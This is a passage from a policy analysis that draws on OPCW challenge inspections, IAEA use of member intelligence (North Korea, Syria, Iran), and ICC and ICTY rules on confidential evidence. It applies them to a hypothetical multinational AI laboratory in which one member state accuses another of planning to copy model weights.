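Protecting secrets also costs money. In October 2026 the Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told diplomats that the OPCW was running out of money because members, particularly the United States, had not paid their dues on time. *Chemical Security Is National Security*, published by Homeland Security Newswire, quotes her warning that the organisation might have to curtail core activities. A state that pays a large share of a laboratory's budget could likewise weaken the protection of its partners' secrets by paying late.

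### Asking for an inspection

A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask it for an explanation. Article IX, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces as *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, gives the suspected state ten days to answer. The requesting state can also demand a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to any place in another member's territory. The requesting state should try to clear the matter up first "whenever possible", but does not have to. A would have good reason to skip this step, since asking C about its plan would warn C. Asking about a dangerous test result would be much safer, because C could run the test anyway.

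A request for a challenge inspection must name the state to be inspected, the place where inspectors will enter it, and the size and type of the site. The detailed rules in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* let the requesting state give the precise location later, if the Director-General can still pass it on in time. They also require the request to describe the suspected violation and include "all appropriate information" behind the concern. Neither text defines "appropriate", so the requesting state has some room to leave out its sources. It has good reason to, because the Director-General must send the request to the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive. The Director-General checks that the request is complete but does not check whether it is true.

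The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop an inspection that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. This takes the votes of three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, and neither the requesting nor the accused state may take part. If both of those states have seats, only 39 members can vote, so any nine of them can let the inspection proceed by not voting against it. Afterwards the council reviews whether the requesting state abused its right, and can consider making it pay some of the costs.

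When the inspectors arrive, they negotiate with the inspected state over what they may see, a process called managed access. The state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit the analysis of samples to whether banned or controlled chemicals are present. It can ask the inspectors to choose at random a certain number of buildings to inspect. In exceptional cases, it can let only individual inspectors enter part of the site. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

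Managed access protects the accused state's unrelated secrets. It also helps A, because C is more likely to accept a search that leaves its other work hidden. Inspectors could look for copies of the weights on C's server without reading the rest of its files. If they found a copy, A would have a second source of evidence that it could safely reveal.

The treaty's timetable would be too slow, however. The inspected state can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive to let them into the site. With 12 hours' notice before they arrive, C would have up to five days to prepare. Meanwhile, inspectors can record and check vehicles leaving the site, but they may not search people or private cars. This may be adequate for drums of nerve agent, but somebody could carry the weights out on a drive in a pocket, send them through a cable or delete the evidence. The laboratory would need to preserve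 its logs and block large transfers before it told C about the request.

The inspectors' findings go to all members in a report limited to information directly related to the treaty. The technical staff keep the detailed evidence in a separate appendix. This division would suit a halt claim fairly well, since B, D and E could learn whether inspectors found the weights without receiving a map of C's computer system. No inspector may come from the requesting or the accused state. The requesting state can propose an observer, who may come from a third country. If the accused state refuses the observer, the final report must record the refusal.

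### The test ban treaty's different vote

The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) has a similar procedure for a suspected nuclear explosion. A request may use data from the treaty's own monitoring network, from "national technical means" (devices such as satellites and seismometers that a state operates itself), or from both. The wording covers lawfully obtained technical information, so A could use a satellite image but probably not a report from an official in C's government.

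The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* requires an inspection request to contain all the data on which it is based, which is more than the "all appropriate information" required by the chemical treaty. The request also reaches more people, so it is harder for a state to rely on an image that would reveal how good its satellites are.

| | Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Nuclear test ban inspection |
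|---|---|---|
| Accused state receives the request | At least 12 hours before inspectors arrive | Within 6 hours |
| Other members receive the request | Executive Council at once | Executive Council at once, all members within 24 hours |
| Vote | Inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council object within 12 hours | Inspection needs at least 30 council votes within 96 hours |
| Maximum length | 84 hours, unless the inspected state agrees to more | 60 days, plus up to 70 more with council approval |
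| Possible penalties for abuse | Paying some of the costs | Paying for preparations, temporary loss of the right to make requests or sit on the council |

A council member that wants to avoid offending either side can abstain. Because the voting rules differ, this helps the accuser under the chemical weapons treaty and the accused under the test ban treaty. The test ban council has 51 seats, and the two states concerned may join its discussion but not vote. If both have seats, 20 abstentions are enough to prevent an inspection. Once an inspection is under way, abstaining helps the accuser under the test ban treaty too. The team sends a progress report within 25 days, and its work continues unless a majority of the council votes to end it.

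Neither voting rule would work unchanged in a laboratory with five members. If A accused C, only B, D and E could vote. Three-quarters of all five members is four votes, so those three could not stop an abusive claim even if they all agreed. The test ban treaty's threshold of 30 votes out of 51 is equivalent to three out of five, so B, D and E would all have to agree, and one friend of C could protect it. The members would do better to set the threshold as a share of the states entitled to vote.

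They would also have to consider what happens if the claim is wrong. An unnecessary challenge inspection lasts at most three and a half days and usually leaves most of the accused state's work undisturbed, and it is meant to establish whether the accusation is true. A halt does most of its harm before anyone has checked the claim. The chemical treaty's presumption in favour of the accuser would therefore be easier to justify for a search of the laboratory's logs, or for a stop of a few days during the search, than for an open-ended halt.

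States could also disagree about what a state must do before it requests an inspection. Under both the chemical treaty and the test ban treaty, members should first make every effort to clarify their concerns when possible, though the test ban treaty gives the suspected state only 48 hours to answer. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) raises the question of whether states will agree on when clarification is possible, or on when they have made "every effort". A laboratory could prevent that dispute by listing the cases in which a claimant may go straight to an inspection, such as when C could destroy the evidence within hours.

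### The record of use

No member of the OPCW had requested a challenge inspection by 2021, 24 years after the chemical weapons treaty took effect. No state has made a real request under the test ban treaty's inspection rules either, because that treaty has not entered into force. Several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. A laboratory can learn from both procedures what states were willing to write down, but not how well the procedures protect a claimant's intelligence.

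The disclosure dilemma may be one reason no state has requested a challenge inspection. But governments may also fear embarrassment if the inspection finds nothing, or a retaliatory request. They have also had milder options. The United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2023) found that the OPCW had successfully managed a range of shortcomings through means including informal clarification and technical assistance.

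Members have also avoided requesting challenge inspections in much graver cases. The United States and its allies bombed sites in Syria on 14 April 2018, a week after the attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2019 law journal article, argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, and questions their choice of one target. Homeland Security Newswire reports that OPCW inspectors confirmed in May 2026 that the former Syrian government had hidden dozens of chemical munitions from them. The absence of requests was therefore not evidence that every member had been complying.

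Governments still make accusations in other ways. In March 2026, Russia's envoy to the OPCW complained that Western countries were using the organisation to make unsubstantiated claims that Iran had a covert chemical weapons programme, according to *West targeting Iran at OPCW*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. Challenge inspections are meant to settle such disputes, but they can do so only if an accuser is willing to request one.

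Ukraine instead published a national report, in November 2026, on Russia's use of riot control agents on the battlefield. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain told other members that the OPCW's technical staff had confirmed the quality of the report's methodology, and called on the OPCW to independently identify those responsible. Ukraine could make its case without revealing an informant in Moscow because it was describing attacks on its own forces, but A has no such report to publish.

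## How the nuclear inspectorate uses intelligence from its members

Governments have passed intelligence to the IAEA since the early 1990s, whereas no state has used secret evidence to request a challenge inspection from the OPCW. The IAEA has used this intelligence to choose places to inspect, to question the states concerned and to report some of them to the United Nations Security Council.

The IAEA's inspections, known as safeguards, check whether a state has declared all its nuclear material and kept it out of weapons. The inspected state tells the agency in confidence how its plants operate. Other states report what they believe that state is hiding, and expect the agency not to reveal how they know.

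### Rules for both kinds of secret

The IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), a letter of complaint from Iran's ambassador to the agency, lists the main rules on confidentiality. The agency's founding Statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information learned through their work. Iran's safeguards agreement, which follows a standard text, adds more detailed rules. The agency, like the OPCW, may ask only for the minimum information it needs. It may share what it obtains only with its Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states, and with staff who need to know, and only as far as the agency's task requires. The Board can publish a summary if the states directly concerned agree. When Iran regards a plant's design as particularly sensitive, it can keep the drawings in the country and let inspectors read them there.

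Many states have also signed an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors into more places. It requires the agency to maintain a "stringent regime" against disclosure, with rules on handling information, on staff contracts and on suspected breaches. The Board approved one in 1997. As at the OPCW, the agency may not declassify a document without the consent of the state that asked for it to be protected, and staff must keep secrets even after they leave.

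Like the OPCW's rules, these rules would give A little protection if it reported on C. The Statute would still bind the staff to secrecy, but C's safeguards agreement is between C and the agency and gives A no rights. The Statute contains little about intelligence from third parties beyond a provision that members should supply information they judge helpful, so A would have to agree privately with the agency on how the agency may use its report.

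The two duties conflict when the agency reports to its Board. It needs details to convince 35 governments, but some are C's secrets and others are A's. Iran complains that the reports give quantities of nuclear material in grams, when its agreement provides for publishing only totals in much coarser units. Iran also wants every report marked confidential and none published without its consent. The agreement gives Iran a stronger case against publishing the details than against reporting them to the Board, because it expressly allows the Board to receive specific information.

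### North Korea and Syria

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium once, producing about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples at its Yongbyon nuclear centre, and the chemistry suggested several rounds of separation over some years. If so, North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it admitted, and it would have needed somewhere to store the waste. American satellite photographs showed two sites near the plant that looked like waste stores, which North Korea seemed to have tried to disguise.

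In February 1993 Hans Blix, the agency's director, showed the Board the photographs in a closed session. Within days the Board called on North Korea to admit inspectors to both places. North Korea answered that they were military sites with no nuclear purpose and objected to the agency's use of another country's intelligence. In March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The Board then found North Korea in breach and reported it to the Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June, but the agency never carried out the inspection it had asked for.

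The photographs persuaded the Board because the agency's own samples had already given the agency a reason to look for waste. The photographs alone could not have shown that plutonium was missing. But persuading the Board did not get inspectors into the sites, and it nearly led to the agency losing all its access to the country. Likewise, A could convince B, D and E, and C could still leave the laboratory with whatever it had already copied.

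In Syria, the agency received the intelligence too late. Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in the east of the country, on 6 September 2007. The United States waited until April 2008 to give the agency its evidence, which included photographs that appeared to show the inside of a reactor before the attack. American officials said they had feared that sharing it earlier would provoke a wider conflict. Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix, complained publicly that the agency should have had the information in time to check it.

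When inspectors reached Dair Alzour in June 2008, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. The inspectors still found particles of processed uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israeli missiles. The agency thought this unlikely, and Syria refused a further visit. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and the council took no action.

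An inspection in August 2007 could probably have settled in a day what the agency, after three years of work, could only call "very likely". Halting AI work need not destroy evidence the way a bombing raid does. If the laboratory stops a training run but keeps the saved copies and access logs, A can present its evidence afterwards and the others can still check it.

### Iran's "alleged studies"

The agency has published more about Iran than about any other case. In 2005 it learned of a collection of documents, supplied by a member state, which it later called the "alleged studies documentation". The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) describes over a thousand pages of letters, reports, presentations, videos and engineering drawings. They cover processing a uranium compound known as green salt, testing high explosives, and redesigning a missile's nose to hold a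 new payload. Each activity could have an innocent explanation, but together they look like work on a nuclear warhead.

Between February and May 2008 the agency showed Iran part of this material and asked for explanations. The agency had received much of it only in electronic form and did not have permission to give Iran copies. Iran replied with a 117-page assessment. Iran confirmed some of the names of people, places and organisations, but concentrated on faults in the documents' form and format and dismissed the documents as forgeries.

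At that stage the agency could not show Iran what connected the uranium work to the missile work. The documents put the work on green salt, a uranium compound, under "Project 5" and the missile work under "Project 111". The agency later saw other documents that supplied the link, so Iran's long reply of 2008 answered a weaker case than the one the agency published in 2011.

The agency sent its November 2011 report, with a detailed annex, to the whole Board. According to the *U.S. Statement to the IAEA on the Application of Safeguards*, the head of safeguards also gave member states a detailed technical briefing on 11 November. The agency judged its information to be "overall, credible" and concluded that Iran had worked on a nuclear explosive device in a structured programme before the end of 2003, and that some of the work might still be going on. A week after the briefing, 32 of the Board's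 35 members, including Russia and China, voted for a resolution that expressed concern but set no penalty.

### How the agency checks a member's intelligence

Acton argues that national intelligence services and international inspectorates have complementary strengths. Intelligence services are more flexible and better at finding the first signs of hidden work. Inspectors can enter a site to confirm or disprove an allegation, because governments accept them as legitimate. Inspectors can therefore check a service's findings on the ground only if the service shares them. Acton notes that arms control agreements generally permit such sharing, but that it is controversial. He thinks states should take steps to make it more common and less disputed.

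To check the documents on the alleged studies, the agency first met several times with the state that had supplied them and asked where they had come from and what forensic tests the state had done on them. It then compared them with information from more than ten other states, including purchasing and financial records, the foreign travel of people said to be involved, and health and safety papers. It also used Iran's answers and what the agency itself had found through satellite images, published articles, inspections and interviews, including one with a leading figure in the smuggling network that had sold Iran nuclear technology. The agency based its verdict on whether all this information agreed about the technical content, the people and organisations, and the dates.

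In one case, the agency suspected that a foreign expert had helped Iran with explosives. It confirmed through three separate routes, including the man himself, that he was in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002. That makes his presence hard to doubt, but it doesn't settle what he was there to do. Officially he was there to help make tiny diamonds with explosives, and he also lectured on the physics of explosions. A single member state had told the agency that he had spent much of his career in another country's nuclear weapons programme.

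The wording of the 2011 report often shows where its information came from. The agency has "been able to verify" some facts, while other information came from two states or from "a Member State". Readers still can't judge how independent these states' information is, because the agency doesn't name them. Ten intelligence services may have ten sources, or several may be repeating what one informant told an ally. The agency's staff can ask about this, but a state that is protecting an informant may not answer fully.

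Later investigations relied more on physical checks. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which the Board had requested the previous November, reviews four places that Iran had not declared. The agency had ground-level photographs of one of them, a former explosives test area it calls Marivan. Staff matched the outline of the mountains in the photographs to commercial satellite images, and in 2020 inspectors compared the photographs with the landscape at the site. These checks established where the photographs were taken, but interpreting the equipment in them still required judgement.

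The agency was also slow to act on an accusation it could not confirm. In September 2018 public reports claimed that Iran had stored nuclear equipment at Turquzabad, a warehouse site in Tehran. The IAEA began watching the site by satellite but did not approach Iran at first. In November it saw people scraping the ground. It questioned Iran in January 2019, and in February inspectors took samples that contained processed uranium. By waiting, the agency avoided repeating a claim it had not checked, but it also gave Iran five months to clear the site.

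### Evidence that the accused state has not seen

Iran has objected throughout that it cannot answer documents it has not received. It repeated this in June 2025 in a reply that the IAEA published as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran said the agency had accused it of making neutron sources, devices that help start a nuclear explosion, without providing any supporting document. It also said that nobody had asked it about uranium containers at Varamin, another of the four places, before the agency wrote about them in its report.

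The IAEA (2025) told its Board early that year that it had in fact given Iran detailed information behind the questions it raised in 2019. The information on Marivan included photographs, and Iran did not respond to it. Inspectors also found processed uranium at three of the four places. Iran did not need foreign intelligence to explain uranium in its own soil, and the agency found the explanations it gave not technically credible.

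That reply is strong on the uranium but weaker on the newest claims. The agency had recently matched particles from Turquzabad to uranium that Iran had processed elsewhere. It acknowledged that it had only just told Iran about the match and that Iran might need more time to respond. Iran denied having received the result. Courts in some countries must give an excluded party at least a summary of the case against it, but Iran could not cite any such right. In the laboratory, C should have a chance to answer each main accusation before the others treat its silence as evidence of guilt.

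Questioning the accused state also risks prompting it to destroy evidence. The agency saw demolition begin at Marivan in July 2019, immediately after it told Iran what the samples from Turquzabad contained. Iran says that scrap collectors took the buildings apart. Iran at first refused inspectors access to the site, and they did not get in until August 2020. The laboratory's staff should therefore copy the logs before they ask C anything.

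### The charge of "intelligence-driven" safeguards

Russia objects to the whole practice more than to any particular document. Hibbs (2012) reports in *Intel Inside* that the agency called its newer approach "information-driven", but Russian diplomats called it "intelligence-driven". They feared that the United States and its allies could use bad information as cover for interfering in countries where Russia had interests. Russia was also unhappy with how the agency had handled information on a former Soviet weapons scientist who had worked in Iran, and it wanted member states to formally approve the new approach. Iran's ambassador adopted the Russian term and claimed that Western governments wanted to use the agency to enter the "national security domain" of developing countries.

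Inspectors who visit only declared sites cannot find undeclared ones. Iran declared its enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow only after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had learned of them from others. The agency has also rejected intelligence from powerful members. In 2003 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, concluded that claims of renewed nuclear work in Iraq were not genuine. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq anyway, so an inspectorate that finds a state's claim false cannot count on stopping that state from acting on it.

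These examples are good evidence against the suggestion that the agency believes whatever Washington tells it, but they don't remove the bias that comes from receiving intelligence about some states and not others. Hibbs adds that the agency is partly to blame for the trouble, because its specialists changed the safeguards system over many years without explaining the changes to member states. The laboratory's members should agree how to handle secret reports before anyone submits one, because once A has accused C, each side will read any proposed rule as an attempt to win that case.

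### Planted material

A state that wants to harm a rival can forge evidence. In 2003 the agency showed that papers appearing to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger were forged. It compared their "form, format, contents and signature" with genuine correspondence, according to Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009). The article argues that the agency was much less strict with the alleged studies, which lacked the security markings and seals expected on secret Iranian papers.

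The account of where those documents came from also changed. According to Common Dreams (2009), American officials first said that they came from a participant's laptop. In a later version, the wife of an Iranian whom German intelligence had recruited smuggled them out. An official told the outlet that there were "holes in the story". One would expect a changing account from a forger, but also from an intelligence service concealing the identity of a real informant, so the change is weak evidence about whether the papers are genuine.

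The agency's checks on the alleged studies made a crude forgery unlikely but were weaker against a careful one. The supplier, which had an interest in the result, had done the forensic work that the agency asked about. Hibbs points out that states degrade secret photographs before handing them over, which makes them harder to authenticate. The studies contained real names and places, as Iran confirmed, but a competent forger would include those too. Records from other states are harder to fake, provided that they are independent.

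Iran also says saboteurs planted the uranium particles. In May 2025 it told the IAEA that a secret network of Iranians and foreigners was probably responsible. As evidence, it offered official papers in Persian, media material and printouts of two emails. The agency had earlier asked whether security cameras at Turquzabad had recorded anything. Iran said it had installed them only after the site became public. The agency replied that photographs, some from Iranian media, showed the cameras there before that. Iran denies that any such photographs appeared in its media.

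The particles are stronger evidence than this argument about cameras. Almost all the uranium metal made at one Iranian laboratory came from a single imported batch, which contained a distinctive trace of a rare form of uranium. Some particles from Turquzabad contain the same trace. To plant them, a saboteur would have needed uranium from that batch, not just contaminated dust from abroad, and the agency had kept the laboratory's declared stock under seal since 2003. Sabotage is still possible, because the agency also believes that some of the uranium went missing.

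A computer log has no such signature. Someone working for A could add a line that makes C's engineer appear to have copied the weights. The laboratory could send each log entry to all five members as the system creates it, so that nobody could change the record later without the others noticing. That would not help if someone copied the weights using the engineer's stolen password, because the log would accurately record a transfer from the engineer's account.

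### Leaks from the agency

In its 2021 letter, Iran complained that Western media regularly obtained the agency's confidential reports before the Board met to discuss them. The agency distributes these reports through a website that, according to Iran, had more than 1,000 users, including some who had left their diplomatic posts but still had active accounts. Iran also accused former staff of revealing what they had learned at work. It asked the agency to limit the reports to Board members and to consider a confidentiality commission like the OPCW's.

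Iran has an obvious interest in keeping these reports out of the newspapers, but others have also described leaks. Early in 2008 a senior official told diplomats in a closed briefing that intelligence agencies from several countries had corroborated parts of the alleged studies. The Washington Post obtained notes of the meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran papers imply atomic subterfuge*. Hibbs says that the weapon calculations published by the Associated Press in 2012 came from officials of a country critical of Iran's programme. In both cases the leak most likely came from a member government with a reason to influence the debate, and more secure storage at the agency's headquarters would not have stopped it.

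Agency documents have also reached the state under investigation. OODA Loop's *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records to Evade Nuclear Probes* (2022) summarises claims by Middle Eastern intelligence officials that the agency's documents circulated among Iranian officials between 2004 and 2006 and helped them prepare for inspectors. Israel's prime minister published some of the Iranian papers. According to Iran International, documents dated 2004 referred to confidential agency material "obtained by intelligence measures". Israel had strong reasons to publish them, and on their own they would have been weak proof.

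The agency's own finding carries more weight. In its report of 31 May 2025, the agency said it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had actively collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Rafael Grossi, the current director, said this dated back a few years, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. Iran called the accusation slanderous and pointed out that the agency had offered no proof. The report was confidential when Reuters described its contents.

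Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, write that the documents Iran obtained included questions that inspectors planned to ask. They favour censuring Iran, so they are not neutral, but they explain that such a theft matters because a state that knows the questions in advance can prepare its records and witnesses. They note that the agency did not explain how Iran obtained the documents. A could also lose its informant if a similar theft occurred from the laboratory.

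The agency's access to Iran soon shrank for other reasons. On 12 June 2025 the Board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and the next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that in July 2025 a new Iranian law suspended cooperation with the agency. Iran had warned in 2005 that its confidential data needed protection because somebody might attack its nuclear plants. The bombing makes that concern harder to dismiss as an excuse, though it does not show that leaked reports helped the attackers.

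### Rival nationals inside the laboratory

The IAEA keeps its files in its own offices in Vienna, and Iran still obtained some of them. C's nationals already work inside the five-member laboratory and might maintain the servers that hold its files. The agency has not said whether Iran used an employee, a foreign diplomat or a break-in, so anyone who copies its defences for a laboratory won't know which one to fix. A should assume that C will eventually read anything stored on the laboratory's ordinary systems.

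A's report is therefore safest if the laboratory never holds it. A could show the report, in a room it controls, to a few cleared readers whom all five members have accepted. They would take away a written conclusion but not the report. Their list of questions for C would need almost as much protection as the report, because they would reveal what A knows.

Cleared readers should not be nationals of A or C. Staff can promise, as the IAEA's do, not to pass information to any government, but that promise gives little protection to an employee whose family lives in C if C's government asks for the information. The drawback of excluding them is that an engineer from C may understand the backup server better than anyone else, and the readers could consult that engineer only through routine questions that conceal what they are looking for. Only nationals of B, D and E would remain, and C may distrust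 those from B because B is A's ally. Readers from countries outside the laboratory would reduce this problem, if A were willing to trust them.

C could also try to shape the group by rejecting people. Iran's safeguards agreement lets it withdraw its acceptance of individual inspectors, and it has repeatedly rejected experienced ones this way, often in response to criticism from other governments. The IAEA says that these removals, made with little or no notice, have damaged its work. Iran replies that 125 inspectors were still assigned to it, and that it cannot be expected to trust nationals of the three European states that had led the resolutions against it. Both concerns are reasonable, so the laboratory could let each member object to a fixed number of readers at the initial appointment, but to none after a claim has arrived.

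The main obstacle to copying the agency's method is time. The agency learned of the alleged studies in 2005, put them to Iran in 2008 and published its assessment in 2011, whereas A may have only a week. Much of the agency's delay came from waiting for permission to visit sites and from questions Iran did not answer. The laboratory could avoid some of that delay by letting its readers examine the logs and test the model without asking C. It could not speed up the comparison with other states' intelligence in the same way, because B or D may have nothing relevant, or may need weeks to decide whether to share what they have.

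## Evidence that its supplier will not release

A may be relying on a report it has no right to share. Suppose the account of C's plan came from an allied intelligence service in state F, which is not part of the laboratory, and F gave it to A on condition that A not pass it on. A's ministers can read the report and act on it, but if they show it to B, they break their promise to F, and F may send them nothing next time.

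F is exercising supplier control, which officials often call originator control and American agencies mark on documents as ORCON. It governs where a document may go next, and is separate from classification, under which a person's clearance and need to know determine whether they may read it. Even if A recognised every clearance that B had issued, A still could not hand over F's report. The OPCW's consent rules give suppliers some of this control, but not reliably when the report is about someone other than the supplier.

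### What war crimes courts promise their suppliers

The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) needed intelligence from governments that did not want it disclosed in court. Rule 70 of its procedure let a government give the prosecutor information in confidence to help find other evidence. The prosecutor could not disclose that information without the supplier's consent, according to *Rule 70 material*, part of a case-law collection kept by the tribunal's successor, the IRMCT. The ICTY's *Decision on the Interpretation and Application of Rule 70*, made in 2002 during the trial of Slobodan Milošević, explains that the rule was meant to encourage suppliers to share information, some of which would otherwise never have reached the prosecutor.

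A government could let an official testify while limiting what the witness discussed or who learned of it, as IRMCT's *Restriction of scope of testimony under Rule 70* describes. But IRMCT's *Interaction between Rules 89(D) and 70(G)* says the judges could exclude such testimony if the restrictions' threat to a fair trial substantially outweighed the testimony's value as proof. They did not have to admit the testimony first to find out how unfair the result would be.

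The International Criminal Court (ICC) has a similar rule in Article 54(3)(e) of its Statute. The prosecutor may agree to keep documents confidential if the prosecutor obtains them only to generate new evidence. Article 93(8), reproduced in the University of Nottingham's *Confidentiality re documents and information*, lets states supply documents on the same terms and consent to disclosure later.

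Under Rule 82 of the court's procedure, quoted in the ICC's *Decision on the consequences of non-disclosure of exculpatory materials* (2008), the prosecutor may use such a document at trial only with the supplier's consent and after showing it to the accused. Once a supplier has released one document for use as evidence, the judges may not order the production of further evidence received from it or summon it as a witness. F could therefore release only the page that looks worst for C, without putting the rest of its file at risk.

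Article 72 deals with states that believe disclosure would harm their national security. They must first try to agree with the court on a more limited form of disclosure, such as a summary, a redacted copy or a closed hearing. If that fails and the evidence is necessary to decide guilt or innocence, the judges can order disclosure in some circumstances. They can also infer that a fact does or does not exist.

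Article 73 is closer to A's position, because it covers documents that a member state received in confidence from someone else. If the court asks for such a document, the member must seek the supplier's consent. If the supplier is also a member, it must either agree or try to settle the matter with the court. If the supplier is a state outside the court and refuses, the member only has to tell the court that it cannot provide the document. Under a rule like this, F could veto disclosure without giving the laboratory any reason.

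### Why the Lubanga trial stopped

Thomas Lubanga founded and led a political group with an armed wing in Ituri, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The ICC charged him with recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight in 2002 and 2003. Much of the prosecutor's material came from the United Nations and from aid and human rights groups, many of whose staff worked in dangerous conditions. According to Lubanga's lawyers, the prosecutor did not dispute that confidentiality agreements covered about 55 per cent of the material from the Congo investigation.

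Less than two weeks before Lubanga's trial was due to begin, the prosecutor still had 207 items that he could not show the defence. About 95 might have helped clear Lubanga, reduce his guilt or discredit prosecution evidence, and the other 112 were relevant to preparing his defence. The undisclosed material included indications that he had acted under duress, had tried to demobilise child soldiers, or had too little control over the people who committed the crimes.

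The prosecutor said that none of this would affect the verdict, but the judges could not check. The United Nations had supplied 156 of the items under an agreement that barred the prosecutor from showing them to any other part of the court, including the judges. In May 2008 the judges promised to keep the documents secret, but the United Nations and at least one other supplier still refused to let the judges see them.

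On 13 June the judges stayed the trial, halting it without ending the case for good. They held that a fair trial includes access to evidence that might help the accused, and that only judges can decide whether to make an exception. They also found that the prosecutor had abused Article 54(3)(e) by routinely using it to collect documents he hoped to present at trial. The article was meant for exceptional documents that lead to other evidence. The ICC accepted that the suppliers had acted in good faith.

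The prosecutor had offered the defence similar evidence from other sources, but the judges doubted that this could ever be an adequate substitute and said that the accused had a right to the withheld evidence as well. He had also suggested that the judges could draw inferences about the missing facts, and drop charges if that was not enough. It is hard to see how they could have done this fairly, since a judge who has not read a document does not know what to infer from it.

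In July the prosecutor asked the judges to lift the stay. By late August the United Nations had agreed to give the defence 53 documents in full and 83 with redactions, and to let the judges read everything it was still withholding. However, the judges would have had to return the papers after reading them, and to remove quotations and paraphrases from their notes until the appeal judges accepted the same terms.

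The ICC's *Decision on the Prosecution's Application to Lift the Stay of Proceedings* (2008) rejected this on 3 September. The judges needed the documents throughout the trial, because a page that looks unimportant at the start may matter after a witness has testified. They also had to be able to give detailed written reasons that the appeal judges could check against the originals. The other suppliers, six non-governmental organisations, had provided 52 documents. Only one of the six, which had provided three of the documents, would let the defence have summaries or redacted copies, and none would let the defence know its name.

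By mid-October all the suppliers had agreed to give the judges full access. The ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of the Prosecutor* (2008) nevertheless upheld the original stay on 21 October and set out a procedure for such cases. The judges must receive the confidential material and decide, with only the prosecutor present, whether the defence would normally be entitled to it. If so, the prosecutor tells the supplier about the ruling and asks for consent to disclose the material. The judges cannot override a refusal, but they must then look for another way to keep the trial fair. A summary may be enough, or the prosecutor may formally accept the relevant fact or withdraw a charge.

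The trial judges lifted the stay that November, and the ICC's *Stay of proceedings in the Lubanga case is lifted* quotes them saying that the reasons for it "have fallen away". The trial opened on 26 January 2009, seven months late. The United Nations had refused in the spring what it offered in the summer, so the prosecution's imminent collapse probably helped change the suppliers' minds.

The documents in dispute might have helped the accused, whereas F's report accuses C. The court's rules already prevent a prosecutor from using an unreleased document to convict someone. The decision is more relevant if F has also told A something that favours C, for example that C's officials later dropped the plan. A should not be able to demand a halt while withholding that second report from everyone. If F forbids A to reveal it, A should at least show it to a cleared reader or withdraw the claim.

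A strict rule is also riskier for the laboratory than it was for the court. Lubanga remained in custody during the stay, although the delay was hard on him and on the victims. If the laboratory sets A's claim aside until F consents, the training run continues and C may copy the weights in the meantime.

### When a refusal counts as evidence

An adverse inference is a conclusion that a party is withholding evidence because the evidence would hurt its case. International courts accept such inferences in principle but have been cautious about drawing them.

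In October 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. Britain had no access to Albanian records and could not prove directly that Albania knew about the mines. In its 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment, the International Court of Justice said a state in this position should have more freedom to rely on indirect evidence. It concluded that Albania must have known, because Albania kept a close watch on the channel and its lookouts would have seen anyone laying mines. But the court said that control of the territory did not by itself prove knowledge, and that its inferences had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

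In the same case, the court asked Britain for the naval orders behind the ships' voyage, which Albania said was not an innocent passage. Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy. The court drew no conclusion from the refusal beyond what the events themselves showed.

The court was similarly reluctant in *Bosnia v. Serbia* in 2007. Bosnia wanted the full records of Serbia and Montenegro's Supreme Defence Council, expecting them to show how far Belgrade had controlled the Bosnian Serb forces. Serbia had given the records to the Yugoslavia tribunal, but the public copies had passages blacked out. According to IWPR, a news organisation that covered the tribunal, the tribunal's judges reportedly granted this secrecy at Serbia's request under a rule protecting national security. Geoffrey Nice, who led the prosecution of Milošević, said he had advised the chief prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, not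 to agree to the secrecy because it had no legal basis. Her office denied the claims and said only judges could decide on such protection.

Bosnia asked the International Court of Justice to demand the complete papers, and suggested that the court could otherwise draw its own conclusions. The court did not demand them, pointing out that Bosnia already had a great deal of other evidence, and said only that it had noted the suggestion. It then found that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide at Srebrenica but had not committed it. The court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented, partly because he thought the missing passages could have helped answer the main questions.

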